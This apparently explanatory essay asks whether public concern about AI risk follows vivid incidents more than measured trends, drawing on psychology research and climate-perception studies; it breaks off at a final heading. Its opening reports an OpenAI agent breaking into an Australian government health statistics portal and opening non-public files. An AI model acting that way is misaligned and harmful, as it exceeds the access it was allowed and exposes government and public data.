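# Why public concern about AI risk follows stories more than trends, compared with climate change

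## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Public concern about AI risk is the worry among non-experts that artificial intelligence will do serious harm. Researchers study it mostly with surveys. Many people who work on AI risk believe that the public reacts to vivid incidents and personal stories, and hardly at all to slow, measurable trends. They often compare AI with climate change, another danger that experts follow largely on charts.

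In June 2026, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal. It opened both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Australians learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The direct harm seems to have been small. Albanese said the government did not believe, at that stage, that the agent had reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

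The other item is a rising trend line that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a jump from about five hours to about twelve between two models released two and a half months apart, though the plausible range for the newer one was 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added METR's latest evidence in November. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeats a description of the chart as "the most important chart in the world" and adds, "You've all seen it." That remark was addressed to readers of LessWrong, a forum where people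 discuss AI risk, who are more likely than the general public to have seen the chart.

Comparing the break-in with the chart is a poor test of the common belief that stories worry the public and trends do not, because the two differ in other ways. Prime Minister Albanese announced the break-in and national broadcasters carried it, while a specialist organisation put the chart on its own website. People might have worried about the chart too if he had held a press conference about it. The break-in was also plainly bad news, whereas a longer time horizon could just as easily appear in an advertisement.

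### Four premises

The belief bundles together four premises, and the evidence for one of them need not support the others:

1. Stories move concern more than trends do.
2. The gap is wider for AI than for climate change.
3. The cause is the way evidence about AI reaches people, and not only a psychology that applies to every risk.
4. Communicators should therefore lead with incidents.

If stories about one person raise concern more than tables of statistics do, but by the same margin for cancer, flooding and AI, then stories do have more effect, but AI doesn't differ from climate change in this way. If the margin is wider for AI, the reason could still be that the issue is newer or that politicians have said less about it, neither of which has to do with charts.

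The claim about how evidence reaches people has the least research behind it. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found many studies of how people see AI's risks but little systematic research on how those perceptions form. An older framework that could help comes from *The Social Amplification of Risk*, in which Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why events that technical experts rate as minor often cause strong public concern. They looked for the answer in how hazards interact with psychology, social life and culture. On that view, the Medicare break-in and the public's response to it should be studied separately, because the public learns about the break-in through reporters and officials.

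Unlike the other premises, the advice to lead with incidents depends on an aim. Someone who wants attention this week and someone who wants people to understand the danger accurately could agree on every fact and still give different advice.

### Concern and salience

Here, an incident is a single reported event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A story is an account of particular people and events in order. A trend is a change in a measured quantity over time. People tend to confuse incidents with stories, but an incident can reach the public without a story, as an entry in an annual count. A trend can also be told as a story. In Cotra's piece, for example, a forecaster makes a prediction in January and by early March finds it much too cautious. So the results of an experiment comparing a story with a statistic don't necessarily apply to incidents and trends.

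Risk perception is how likely and how bad people judge a danger to be. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) stress that what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into action. Their database holds about 1,800 AI survey questions from 218 studies, and they found that the vast majority are about what people think. If incidents mainly affect feelings or behaviour, most existing surveys would be poorly suited to detecting the effect.

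Salience is different again, and means how much an issue is on people's minds. A nurse in Leeds might tell a pollster that she is "very concerned" about AI, then later name hospital waiting lists when asked for the most important problem facing the country. Her answers are consistent, because the first question named AI and let her be very concerned about twenty other things as well, while the second made her think of an issue herself and name only one. If everyone in the country answered as she did, measured concern about AI would be very high and its measured salience would be zero.

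Experts show a similar pattern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated the severity of risks within their own expertise, and all of them picked three top concerns from a list of 24. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th by severity but 8th among the top concerns. The paper offers salience, or how readily a risk comes to mind, as one possible reason. However, the two rankings come from different sets of raters, which may explain some of the gap.

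So "stories move concern" can mean at least two things. A break-in could lead more people to mention AI unprompted without changing their answers on a worry scale. Steady news about AI capabilities could raise their worry ratings without making them more likely to mention AI unprompted.

### The availability heuristic

The usual psychological argument that incidents strongly influence public concern starts from Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper. *Availability* proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut, the availability heuristic, is mostly sensible, because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

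In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. Yet 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess for every letter was that first place is twice as common. It is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place. The bias remained in a variant of the study in which people were paid for accuracy.

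People's judgments of danger seem to follow the same pattern. *Availability*, an essay by the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which people judged that accidents kill about as many people as disease does, and that homicide is more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. Yudkowsky suggests this is because people talk about murders more.

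But researchers can check people's estimates of letters and deaths against actual counts, and there is no such count for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman saw this difficulty. In their openly speculative last section, on events too unusual to count, they suggest that people judge such events by how readily a plausible scenario comes to mind. Their examples are a driver who thinks an accident more likely after passing an overturned car, and a film-goer who thinks accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing it in a film. These passages bear most directly on AI, but they are illustrations that the paper did not test by experiment. Tversky and Kahneman also describe the rise as temporary. If availability alone explained concern about AI, concern should jump after an incident and sink back as the memory fades, and a lasting change would need another explanation.

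In the same section, Tversky and Kahneman expect people to imagine futures "in which many factors do not vary at all". A trend is a factor that varies, so on this account people would tend to picture next year's dangers with this year's AI. This mechanism differs from the one in the boiling-frog story, where people stop noticing the change itself. Tversky and Kahneman also quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that flood-plain managers thought worth worrying about.

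That observation complicates the advice to lead with incidents. The Medicare break-in makes the danger easier to imagine, but it may also make the danger seem smaller, because people who think of AI risk mainly through that example will picture some files on a statistics website.

### The affect heuristic

Besides ease of recall, people also use their feelings as a shortcut. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argued that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their overall good or bad feeling about it, its "affect". People who like a technology tend to rate it as useful and safe, while people who dislike it rate it as useless and dangerous. Yet actual risks and benefits probably rise together to some extent, since society tends to ban things that are dangerous and useless.

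To test whether feeling was responsible, rather than a weighing of pros and cons, Finucane and colleagues limited how long some participants had to think. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and cellular phones. About half had 5.2 seconds per rating. For each item, the researchers correlated risk ratings with benefit ratings across the students. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, as expected if hurried people rely more on a general impression. The sample was small, and the difference between the groups was only borderline significant when the researchers instead computed the correlations within each student.

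In a second experiment, people who learned that a technology such as nuclear power had higher benefits judged its risks to be lower, and vice versa. This is the better-supported half of the paper. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication with two larger studies, found the same effect.

For AI, this suggests an explanation that goes somewhat beyond the vividness of incidents. News of a break-in could make people like AI less, and so raise its perceived risk even in areas unrelated to hacking. A rising time horizon might do the opposite. To a reader who does not already fear capable AI, a line showing that models can finish longer and longer jobs is good news about a product, and good news about benefits tends to lower perceived risk. Most people would not see good news in a chart of global temperature. This is a conjecture, since nobody in these experiments saw either chart, but it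 would give a reason, largely unrelated to stories, for the gap between stories and trends to be wider for AI than for climate change. Benefits do weigh heavily in how people judge AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, had 1,110 members of the public rate possible AI developments, and found that perceived risk counted for about half as much as perceived benefit in their overall judgments.

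### Dread and unfamiliarity

Neither heuristic explains why some hazards frighten people more than others that kill as many. The psychologist Paul Slovic studied this by having people rate hazards on many qualities, a method called the psychometric paradigm, which he set out in *Perception of risk* (1987). The ratings tend to reduce to two dimensions. One is dread, which covers whether the harm seems uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary, terrifying and spread over many people. The other is unfamiliarity, also called unknown risk, which covers whether the hazard is new, slow to show its effects, and poorly understood by the people exposed to it and by science. Plane crashes are a standard case of dread. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* contrasts them with heart disease, which kills far more people, but one at a time and in different places.

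The two dimensions are a useful summary, but they do not fit every hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* found that ratings of COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines did not always fall along these dimensions.

Where does AI fall? Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe it as a typical case of high novelty and low perceived control, and link both to higher perceived risk. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, put the matter to 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in the IT sector. The workers scored seven digital hazards from 1 to 7 on overall risk and on nine items that measure dread and unfamiliarity. The averages were:

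| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

The workers rated generative AI as by far the least familiar hazard, in the middle on dread, and the second least risky. Those who dreaded it more rated it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but unfamiliarity was essentially uncorrelated with perceived risk (−0.05). At least in this sample, the correlations Carbone and colleagues report seem to count against their interpretation of the high unfamiliarity score as a sign of how much novel technologies shape public concern.

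The low overall score needs careful interpretation. Four of the seven hazards are attacks or crimes by definition, while generative AI and internet browsing, which came last, are things people use every day. The questionnaire also described generative AI as a tool for making text, images and video, and listed ChatGPT among the examples. Workers may therefore have been rating that kind of tool rather than an agent that breaks into a government website.

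Still, if perceived risk follows dread, the newness of AI will not by itself make people afraid of it, and some incidents won't either. The Medicare break-in killed nobody and, as far as Albanese knew, exposed no one's records, so it scores low on most components of dread. Any alarm it caused probably came more from what people inferred from it about later systems, or from seeing a prime minister angry about it on television.

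## Whether stories change beliefs more than statistics do

The first premise, that stories affect concern more than trends do, relies heavily on psychology experiments unrelated to AI. These experiments measured how much people gave to charity after reading about one child or about millions, how much an anecdote or a statistic persuaded them, and what they still believed a day later. The results are mixed, and the most famous one has held up worst.

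Hardly any of these studies compare stories with trends in the strict sense. Most compare them with a statistic that describes a single moment, such as the number of people who are hungry. A story that changes beliefs more than such a number would probably also change them more than a rising trend, but that is an extrapolation.

### The identifiable victim effect

In 1987, a small child whom the press called Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas, and the public sent more than $700,000, while charities that feed thousands of starving children struggle to raise money. Cases like these suggested that one named victim moves people more than many unnamed ones, which is called the identifiable victim effect.

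The standard demonstration is in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). An experimenter offered 121 people sitting alone in the student centre of a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in a survey about technology products. With their payment, in one-dollar bills, they received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read a version with statistics, including that food shortages affected more than three million children in Malawi and that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food. One of the statistics was a trend, a 42 percent fall in Zambia's maize production since 2000. Others saw a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read that any money they gave would go to her.

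Half of the people first read a short lesson explaining that specific individuals usually get a stronger reaction than statistics do. In a later experiment with 159 people, Small and colleagues dropped the lesson and added a letter that combined Rokia with the statistics. The average gifts, out of a possible $5, were:

| Letter | First experiment, no lesson | First experiment, after the lesson | Later experiment |
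|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 | $1.14 |
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 | $2.38 |
| Rokia and statistics | not tested | not tested | $1.43 |

The lesson narrowed the gap in donations by cutting gifts to Rokia by more than half, while gifts to the statistical victims barely changed. In the combined letter, adding the numbers after Rokia's story removed about three quarters of her advantage. This result is more worrying for communicators, because a story followed by the numbers looks like the obvious compromise.

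Small and colleagues explain the gap by saying that one child arouses sympathy in a way that a number does not. Their data only partly support this. People who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, but among those who read about Rokia without the lesson, stronger feelings were more clearly linked to larger donations.

Another possible explanation, which goes back to work such as *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997), is that people respond to proportions. Ten deaths in a village of 200 cause more alarm than ten deaths in a country of many millions. Rokia is one victim out of one, so a $2 gift seems to deal with a good part of the problem, but it makes no visible difference to three million children. If this is right, people give less to the larger group because they think their money would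 be useless there, and they could still be extremely worried about famine.

Even if the result is solid, the experiment can show only a limited amount about public concern, because Small and colleagues measured gifts. Someone who gives $3 to Rokia and someone who gives $1 after reading the statistics could hold the same beliefs about how common or deadly hunger is.

### What survived replication

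The result does not look reliable. A meta-analysis that pooled 41 tests of the effect from earlier experiments found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero (0.003 to 0.10). That correlation corresponds to a difference of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Gifts in the Rokia experiment had a standard deviation of about $2, so an effect of that size would have raised the average gift by about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 increase that Small and colleagues found.

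The correlation varied with how victims were presented. It was 0.10 for a single identified victim and slightly negative for an identified group. The effect was small in studies that showed a photograph and essentially zero in those that gave only a name or an age. Even under the most favourable conditions, the correlation was only about 0.13, and in the largest study, with 12,802 people, it was 0.004.

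Maier and colleagues (2024) ran a new version of the Rokia experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as a failure. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, compared with 6% in the original experiment, and the confidence interval ruled out anything above 0.3%. Researchers who reran another classic study with 1,835 Americans, using letters about either one sick child or eight, also found no advantage for an identified child. But the $5 that people could give away was imaginary. The average answer was already around $3 and many people chose the maximum, which left less room for one letter to draw larger answers than another.

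Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier meta-analysis with a method that tries to correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. They estimated an average correlation of 0.002, which deserves less weight than the result of the new experiment. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method can pull an estimate towards zero both through its starting assumptions about the likely size of an effect and by averaging in a model where the effect is exactly zero. If that's right, an estimate near zero isn't by itself evidence that the effect is absent.

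However, other evidence supports the failed replications. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a review by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam of which findings about giving replicate. The identifiable victim effect failed to replicate both in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. A related technique called "unit asking" did replicate. Fundraisers raise more money when they get donors to think about helping one person before deciding how many to help.

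A photograph of one poor child might still bring in a little extra when real money is at stake. That's a much weaker claim than the one people usually cite this research for, and it barely supports the idea that numbers can't move the public.

### Anecdotes against statistics

Research on persuasion addresses the question more directly, because it measures what people believe or intend after reading a message. *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* (Allen and Preiss, 1997) pooled the experiments then available and found statistical evidence slightly more persuasive than narrative evidence, contrary to the idea that stories change beliefs more.

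Later work suggests that whether statistics or stories have more influence depends on what researchers measure. Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention*, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while narratives had more influence on what people intended to do. This makes some sense, because people can judge how dangerous smoking is from a figure for how many smokers get lung cancer. An account of one man's diagnosis is little help in judging the risk, but it may well leave a smoker wanting to quit.

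Whether stories or statistics persuade more also depends on the subject. In *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, Freling and colleagues (2020) found that anecdotes become more persuasive relative to statistics when people are emotionally engaged: when the threat is severe, the issue is their health, or the decision affects them personally. Statistics are more persuasive when engagement is low. A parent choosing a treatment for a serious illness is therefore more likely than a shopper choosing a printer to give one bad outcome too much weight.

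Public concern about a risk depends partly on how likely people believe it is, and in these findings statistics change beliefs more than stories do on average. But anecdotes work best when a danger seems very bad. This evidence contradicts the premise that stories are always more persuasive, though a narrower version, limited to severe threats and to what people feel moved to do, is still plausible.

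### What people remember a day later

Persuasion experiments usually measure beliefs soon after people read the message, but an effect has to last longer than that to shape public opinion. The strongest evidence for stories comes from an experiment that measured beliefs a day later.

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022), participants learned about three hypothetical products, such as a restaurant, each with a number of reviews. For each product, they guessed the chance that a randomly selected review was positive. Every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely at the outset, so the right guess was 50% without further information. More accurate guesses gave a better chance of winning $30.

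Each participant then received a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing about the third. One statistic was that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. One story described a single randomly selected review, which was negative, and the experience of the reviewer, Justin. The raw fish looked stale, the sushi rolls fell apart on the plate, the waiter was rude, and Justin left determined never to return.

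In this set-up, the story should change beliefs about as much as the statistic. If every share of positive reviews is equally likely at the start, the rational guess is the number of positive reviews seen plus one, divided by the total number seen plus two. That gives (4 + 1) / (13 + 2) for the statistic and (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) for the story, both of which equal one third. (The exact figures differ a little because each product has a limited number of reviews.) One review matters this much only because participants knew nothing beforehand. In ordinary life, a diner who already knows the restaurant's average rating should barely react to Justin's review.

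Participants guessed immediately and again the next day, and they learned nothing new in between. If stories and statistics differed in how convincing they were, the difference should already appear in the first guess, so the researchers could attribute later changes in the guesses to memory. They measured the effect of each piece of information by how far it moved guesses away from 50%, and also asked participants to write down whatever they remembered. The final sample was 985 people.

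| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the guess immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Effect on the guess a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the effect lost | 73% | 32% |
| Participants who recalled what type of information they had received and whether it was positive or negative | 27% | 61% |

The journal version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) also reports that the statistic's effect on beliefs faded by 73% within a day and the story's by 32%. The statistic had a slightly larger effect at first, in line with the persuasion research, but less than half the story's effect a day later. Only 7% of participants could reproduce the statistic, while 45% mentioned details of the story without prompting.

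At these rates, a story that initially changes beliefs less than a statistic can have the larger effect a day later. Suppose a statistic about burglary raises one reader's estimate of her risk by 20 percentage points, and a story about a burglary raises another reader's estimate by 10. The next day, the statistic retains 27% of its effect, or 5.4 points, while the story retains 68%, or 6.8 points. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which works better, depending on which day they questioned the readers. A story needs only about 40% of the statistic's initial effect (0.27 / 0.68) to match it after a day.

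The same rates can't be assumed to hold for Wednesday and Thursday, because Graeber and colleagues measured only one day, and forgetting often slows after a fast start. The percentages are also averages for product reviews, in which few people have much at stake.

### Why the statistic fades faster

Graeber and colleagues explain the difference by cued recall. A question works as a cue, and people tend to retrieve memories that resemble it. Other memories that resemble the cue make the right one harder to retrieve. When participants have to guess about the restaurant again, they can easily confuse "4 of 13 were positive" with other numbers from the day before, but only one of their memories involves stale fish.

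The researchers tested this account by changing how much the memories could interfere with each other. When they raised the number of products from one to three to six, the gap between stories and statistics grew. When they made the stories more alike, the stories' effect faded more. When they made the products more alike, the effects of both stories and statistics faded more, presumably because people mixed up which information belonged to which product. In the final version of the paper, Graeber and his co-authors also report that people recall a story better when its content is closer to the question that prompts the memory.

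Most of the gap came from people failing to recall anything useful, which happened in 73% of cases for statistics and 39% for stories. There was virtually no gap among people who remembered the type of information and its direction. So statistics lost influence overnight because people forgot them, not because they became less convincing.

Participants saw each statistic once and could not look it up again, but many real trends are reported repeatedly, as unemployment is every month. If statistics change beliefs less because people struggle to recall them, repetition should help them a lot, perhaps more than it helps stories, since the effect of statistics fades more between showings. Graeber and colleagues did not test this, and each new monthly figure also competes in memory with last month's, which is very similar.

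Stories also seem to have an advantage that does not depend on forgetting. In *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), 1,500 participants each judged four hypothetical companies from one analyst's recommendation, given either alone or with a story that pointed the same way. For two of the companies, participants then learned that the recommendation was about a different company, so their guesses should have returned to where they started. Their guesses stayed 4.2 points off after a story, compared with about 1 point after a recommendation alone. Roughly a third of the average effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

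Three extra points out of a hundred is a small effect, but it came from information that people knew to be irrelevant, and they had no time to forget the correction. The persistence of stories therefore seems likely to both help and hinder anyone who wants the public to be well informed, because a story that turns out to be wrong is harder to correct than a number.

### Vividness, a single victim and a plot

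Rokia's letter and Justin's dinner are both stories in the loose sense, but they have little in common. The letter has a photograph and a victim, but almost nothing happens in it. Justin is hardly a victim, and his dinner is a sequence of events that ends in a decision. People who say stories beat statistics could be talking about vivid detail, a single victim, or a plot in which one event causes the next.

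A description of a faulty heater can have vivid detail, a single victim, or a causal plot without the other two. "The plastic blistered and the room filled with black smoke" is vivid, but it has no victim and doesn't explain the cause. "One person in this town was injured" has a single victim but no detail. "The thermostat sticks, the element overheats, and the curtain above it catches fire" has a causal plot but no victim.

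The evidence for the effect of a single victim is the weakest. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports the cleanest test. People were asked to give money for a needy family's house, and some were told that the family "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected". Nobody learned anything else about the family. People gave more when the choice had already been made, which suggests that a definite victim can matter even without vivid detail. *The identified victim effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) found that identifying a single victim increased what people would give, but identifying the members of a group had essentially no effect. However, one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments failed to replicate with the 1,835 Americans, so it would be unwise to rely much on either result. Researchers have since tested named victims in stories about AI.

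Vividness has better support, and the two experiments on stories and beliefs help to separate the effect of detail from that of emotional charge. In the experiment by Graeber and colleagues, participants correctly recalled 61% of stories whose details all matched the review, 55% of those with mixed details and 49% of those with neutral details, against 27% of statistics. Musolff and colleagues found that discredited stories left a trace on beliefs only if they were clearly favourable or unfavourable. Neutral detail therefore seems to be enough to make information easier to remember, but not to keep it influencing people after a correction.

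None of these experiments isolates the effect of the plot. Nobody compared Justin's evening with the same details in random order, or gave participants a causal explanation with no person in it. This is a serious gap because the plot is the one part of a story that someone presenting a trend could easily add. Musolff and colleagues distinguish stories, which are accounts of specific events that people use as data, from narratives, which organise how people interpret data. By that definition, an explanation of why burglaries are rising is a narrative, and it can accompany a chart as well as a victim's story.

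Some indirect evidence suggests that this kind of borrowing works. In a follow-up experiment, Graeber and colleagues gave people a statistic and asked them to imagine a typical review. Imagining the review made no difference to their immediate guesses, but the statistic had more influence the next day, even though they had made up the details themselves.

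## Why gradual change goes unnoticed, and what the boiling frog gets wrong

Most experiments on stories compare them with a number that describes a single moment. Trends have an extra problem, because people may get used to a slow change while it is still happening. In the usual illustration, the tale of the boiling frog, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water that is slowly heated stays there until it dies. Al Gore used the tale to describe global warming in 1989, and AI researchers now use it to describe AI.

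The boiling frog story is wrong about healthy frogs, except perhaps when the water heats extremely slowly. It is partly right about people, who stop remarking on slow changes but still seem to mind them.

### The frog experiments

In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who was looking for the seat of the soul, tested whether a frog's spinal cord could respond to danger without the brain. He removed some frogs' brains and slowly heated the frogs in water, and they stayed where they were. An intact frog noticed the danger but couldn't escape. According to a description quoted in Today I Found Out's *Will a Frog Actually Allow Itself to be Boiled Alive*, it grew uneasy at 25 °C, struggled harder and harder to get out, and died at 42 °C.

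Goltz had heated the water by nearly 4 °C a minute. Three years later, Heinzmann took 90 minutes to heat it from about 21 °C to 37.5 °C, and reported that even a normal frog made no attempt to leave. Carl Fratscher heated the water even more slowly in 1875, and two of his uninjured frogs stayed in it until they stopped breathing. When he turned up the flame under another frog, it became very agitated and tried to get out. William Sedgwick, who reviewed these experiments in 1888, concluded that the different heating rates explained the different results.

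Biologists now say that a healthy frog will leave as its surroundings slowly heat up. In 2018, researchers in São Paulo heated 15 healthy bullfrogs in a dry container. All 15 got out, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the speed of heating made no difference. Of 15 severely dehydrated frogs, eight stayed and died. Baird (2012) writes in *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety* that a frog will try to escape no matter how slowly the water warms. That goes slightly beyond the São Paulo evidence, because even the slowest heating there was faster than Fratscher's. The tale is also wrong that a frog dropped into boiling water will jump out, because the frog dies before it can jump.

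The boiling frog story has some truth to it. Northwestern University's *Researchers Identify Brain Center Responsible for Responses to Rapid Temperature Change* (2023) reports that flies are more likely to react to fast heating than to slow, and describes a brain pathway that detects rapid threats. But a fly's reflex is weak evidence about public opinion, which researchers can study directly.

### How quickly people's idea of normal moves

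People stop noticing a slow change when their standard of what is normal moves along with it. This is called a shifting baseline, an idea that the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly applied to declining fish stocks in 1995. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how fast the baseline for weather moves. The study counted the tweets about weather in each county and week, out of 2.18 billion that people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016. The more weather tweets a temperature produced, the more remarkable people presumably found it.

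The method works because the United States has warmed unevenly. By 2011–2015, some counties were much warmer in a given week of the year than they had been in the 1980s, while others were about the same or cooler. So the researchers could compare reactions to the same temperature where it had become common and where it was still new. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud, season and the number of Twitter users.

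In cold weather, a week 3 °C below the local seasonal norm of the 1980s at first led people to tweet more about the weather, but after more than five years of such weeks, it no longer did. People seemed to stop remarking on unusual heat even faster, though those estimates were less precise and much weaker when the researchers included drier places. From the cold-weather results, Moore and colleagues estimated that people compare the temperature with the weather of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the years two to four back.

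Suppose a town warms by 0.03 °C every year, and its residents compare each year with a baseline centred five years back. They can notice only five years' worth of warming, or 0.15 °C, however much the town has warmed in total.

| Years of warming | Total warming | Rise in the baseline | Warming that residents notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 °C | 0.15 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 25 | 0.75 °C | 0.60 °C | 0.15 °C |
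| 50 | 1.50 °C | 1.35 °C | 0.15 °C |

The warming people can notice is the yearly rate of warming multiplied by the lag of their baseline, so it doesn't depend on how much warming has already happened. Ordinary variation between years can easily mask warming of 0.15 °C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate this century under a high-emissions scenario. Even with high emissions, 26% of years on average were cooler than people would expect.

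The arithmetic is different for a quantity that grows by a constant percentage, as some measures of AI do. Something that doubles every year is 32 times its level of five years earlier, so a baseline with a five-year lag would hide very little of the growth. If the baseline were only six months old, the same quantity would seem about 40% above normal. People might well get used to new AI abilities that quickly, and they also tend to underestimate this kind of growth (exponential growth bias). But the estimate of two to eight years comes from weather, and applying it to AI would require new evidence.

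### People stop mentioning the weather but still mind it

The frog in the tale dies because it doesn't feel the danger. To see whether people also stop feeling the effects of a gradual change, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that contained no weather words. Uncomfortable temperatures made those tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of the same weather, when people had long stopped mentioning it. Kerlin, in *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, quotes Moore as saying that "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it". Moore calls this a true boiling-frog effect, although these people still felt the discomfort, unlike the frog in the usual telling.

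A count of weather tweets is closer to a measure of salience than of risk perception, since nobody asked the people tweeting how worried they were. So the study is good evidence that people stop talking about slow warming, but much weaker evidence that they stop worrying about it. Moore and colleagues did try to connect the two, and found that belief in climate change across counties was related to how unusual recent temperatures were against the shifting baseline, even after controlling for total warming since the 1980s. They describe this result as initial and say that establishing the connection needs more work.

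The study also covers only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to get used to storms, droughts, wildfires and floods, because these do more damage and stand out more. This would fit the belief that people react to incidents, but Moore and colleagues did not test it. News organisations could also have caused some of the fading. Their own accounts made up less than 5% of a sample of the tweets, but if editors tire of a subject, their readers may talk about it less.

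### The lake that no longer freezes

If slow changes stop being remarkable, it might help to present them in a way that makes them look less gradual. This idea came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, where people once skated every year. As an undergraduate, Grace Liu interviewed longtime residents and searched newspaper archives to reconstruct when the lake had frozen. Princeton University (2021) reports that she also compared it with 19 other lakes around the world that freeze in some years but not others, and found that they too were freezing less often. Princeton residents had noticed that they were skating less, but Liu told Grist, an environmental news site, that they "didn't necessarily connect this trend to climate change".

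In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. One group saw a chart of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The two sets of data had matching correlations, so the trend was equally strong in both. Participants then rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10.

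The lake group gave an average rating of 7.5, against 6.6 for the temperature group, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures. A second experiment used real records from five lakes in the Northern Hemisphere and found a similar gap, 7.8 against 6.7. Grist reports that the effect persisted when the researchers drew a trend line across the temperatures, so failure to see the slope among the scattered points doesn't fully explain it.

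The published effect size is *d* = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), meaning the two groups' average ratings were 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 66% of people who saw the lake chart would give a higher rating than the average person who saw the temperature chart, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Accounts of the study differ on how many people took part. The safest figures to cite are those in the paper's abstract, which gives 799 for the experiments behind the main result and 398 for the follow-ups. SciComm Bites lists 766, 235 and 392 people in three experiments, while the researchers' own blog post, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, gives over 700 for the first and about 400 for the last. Dubey, who co-wrote the paper, puts the total at over 2,000 in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*. Some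 of these figures may include people the researchers later excluded, or experiments that other accounts leave out.

### Why the lake chart seems worse

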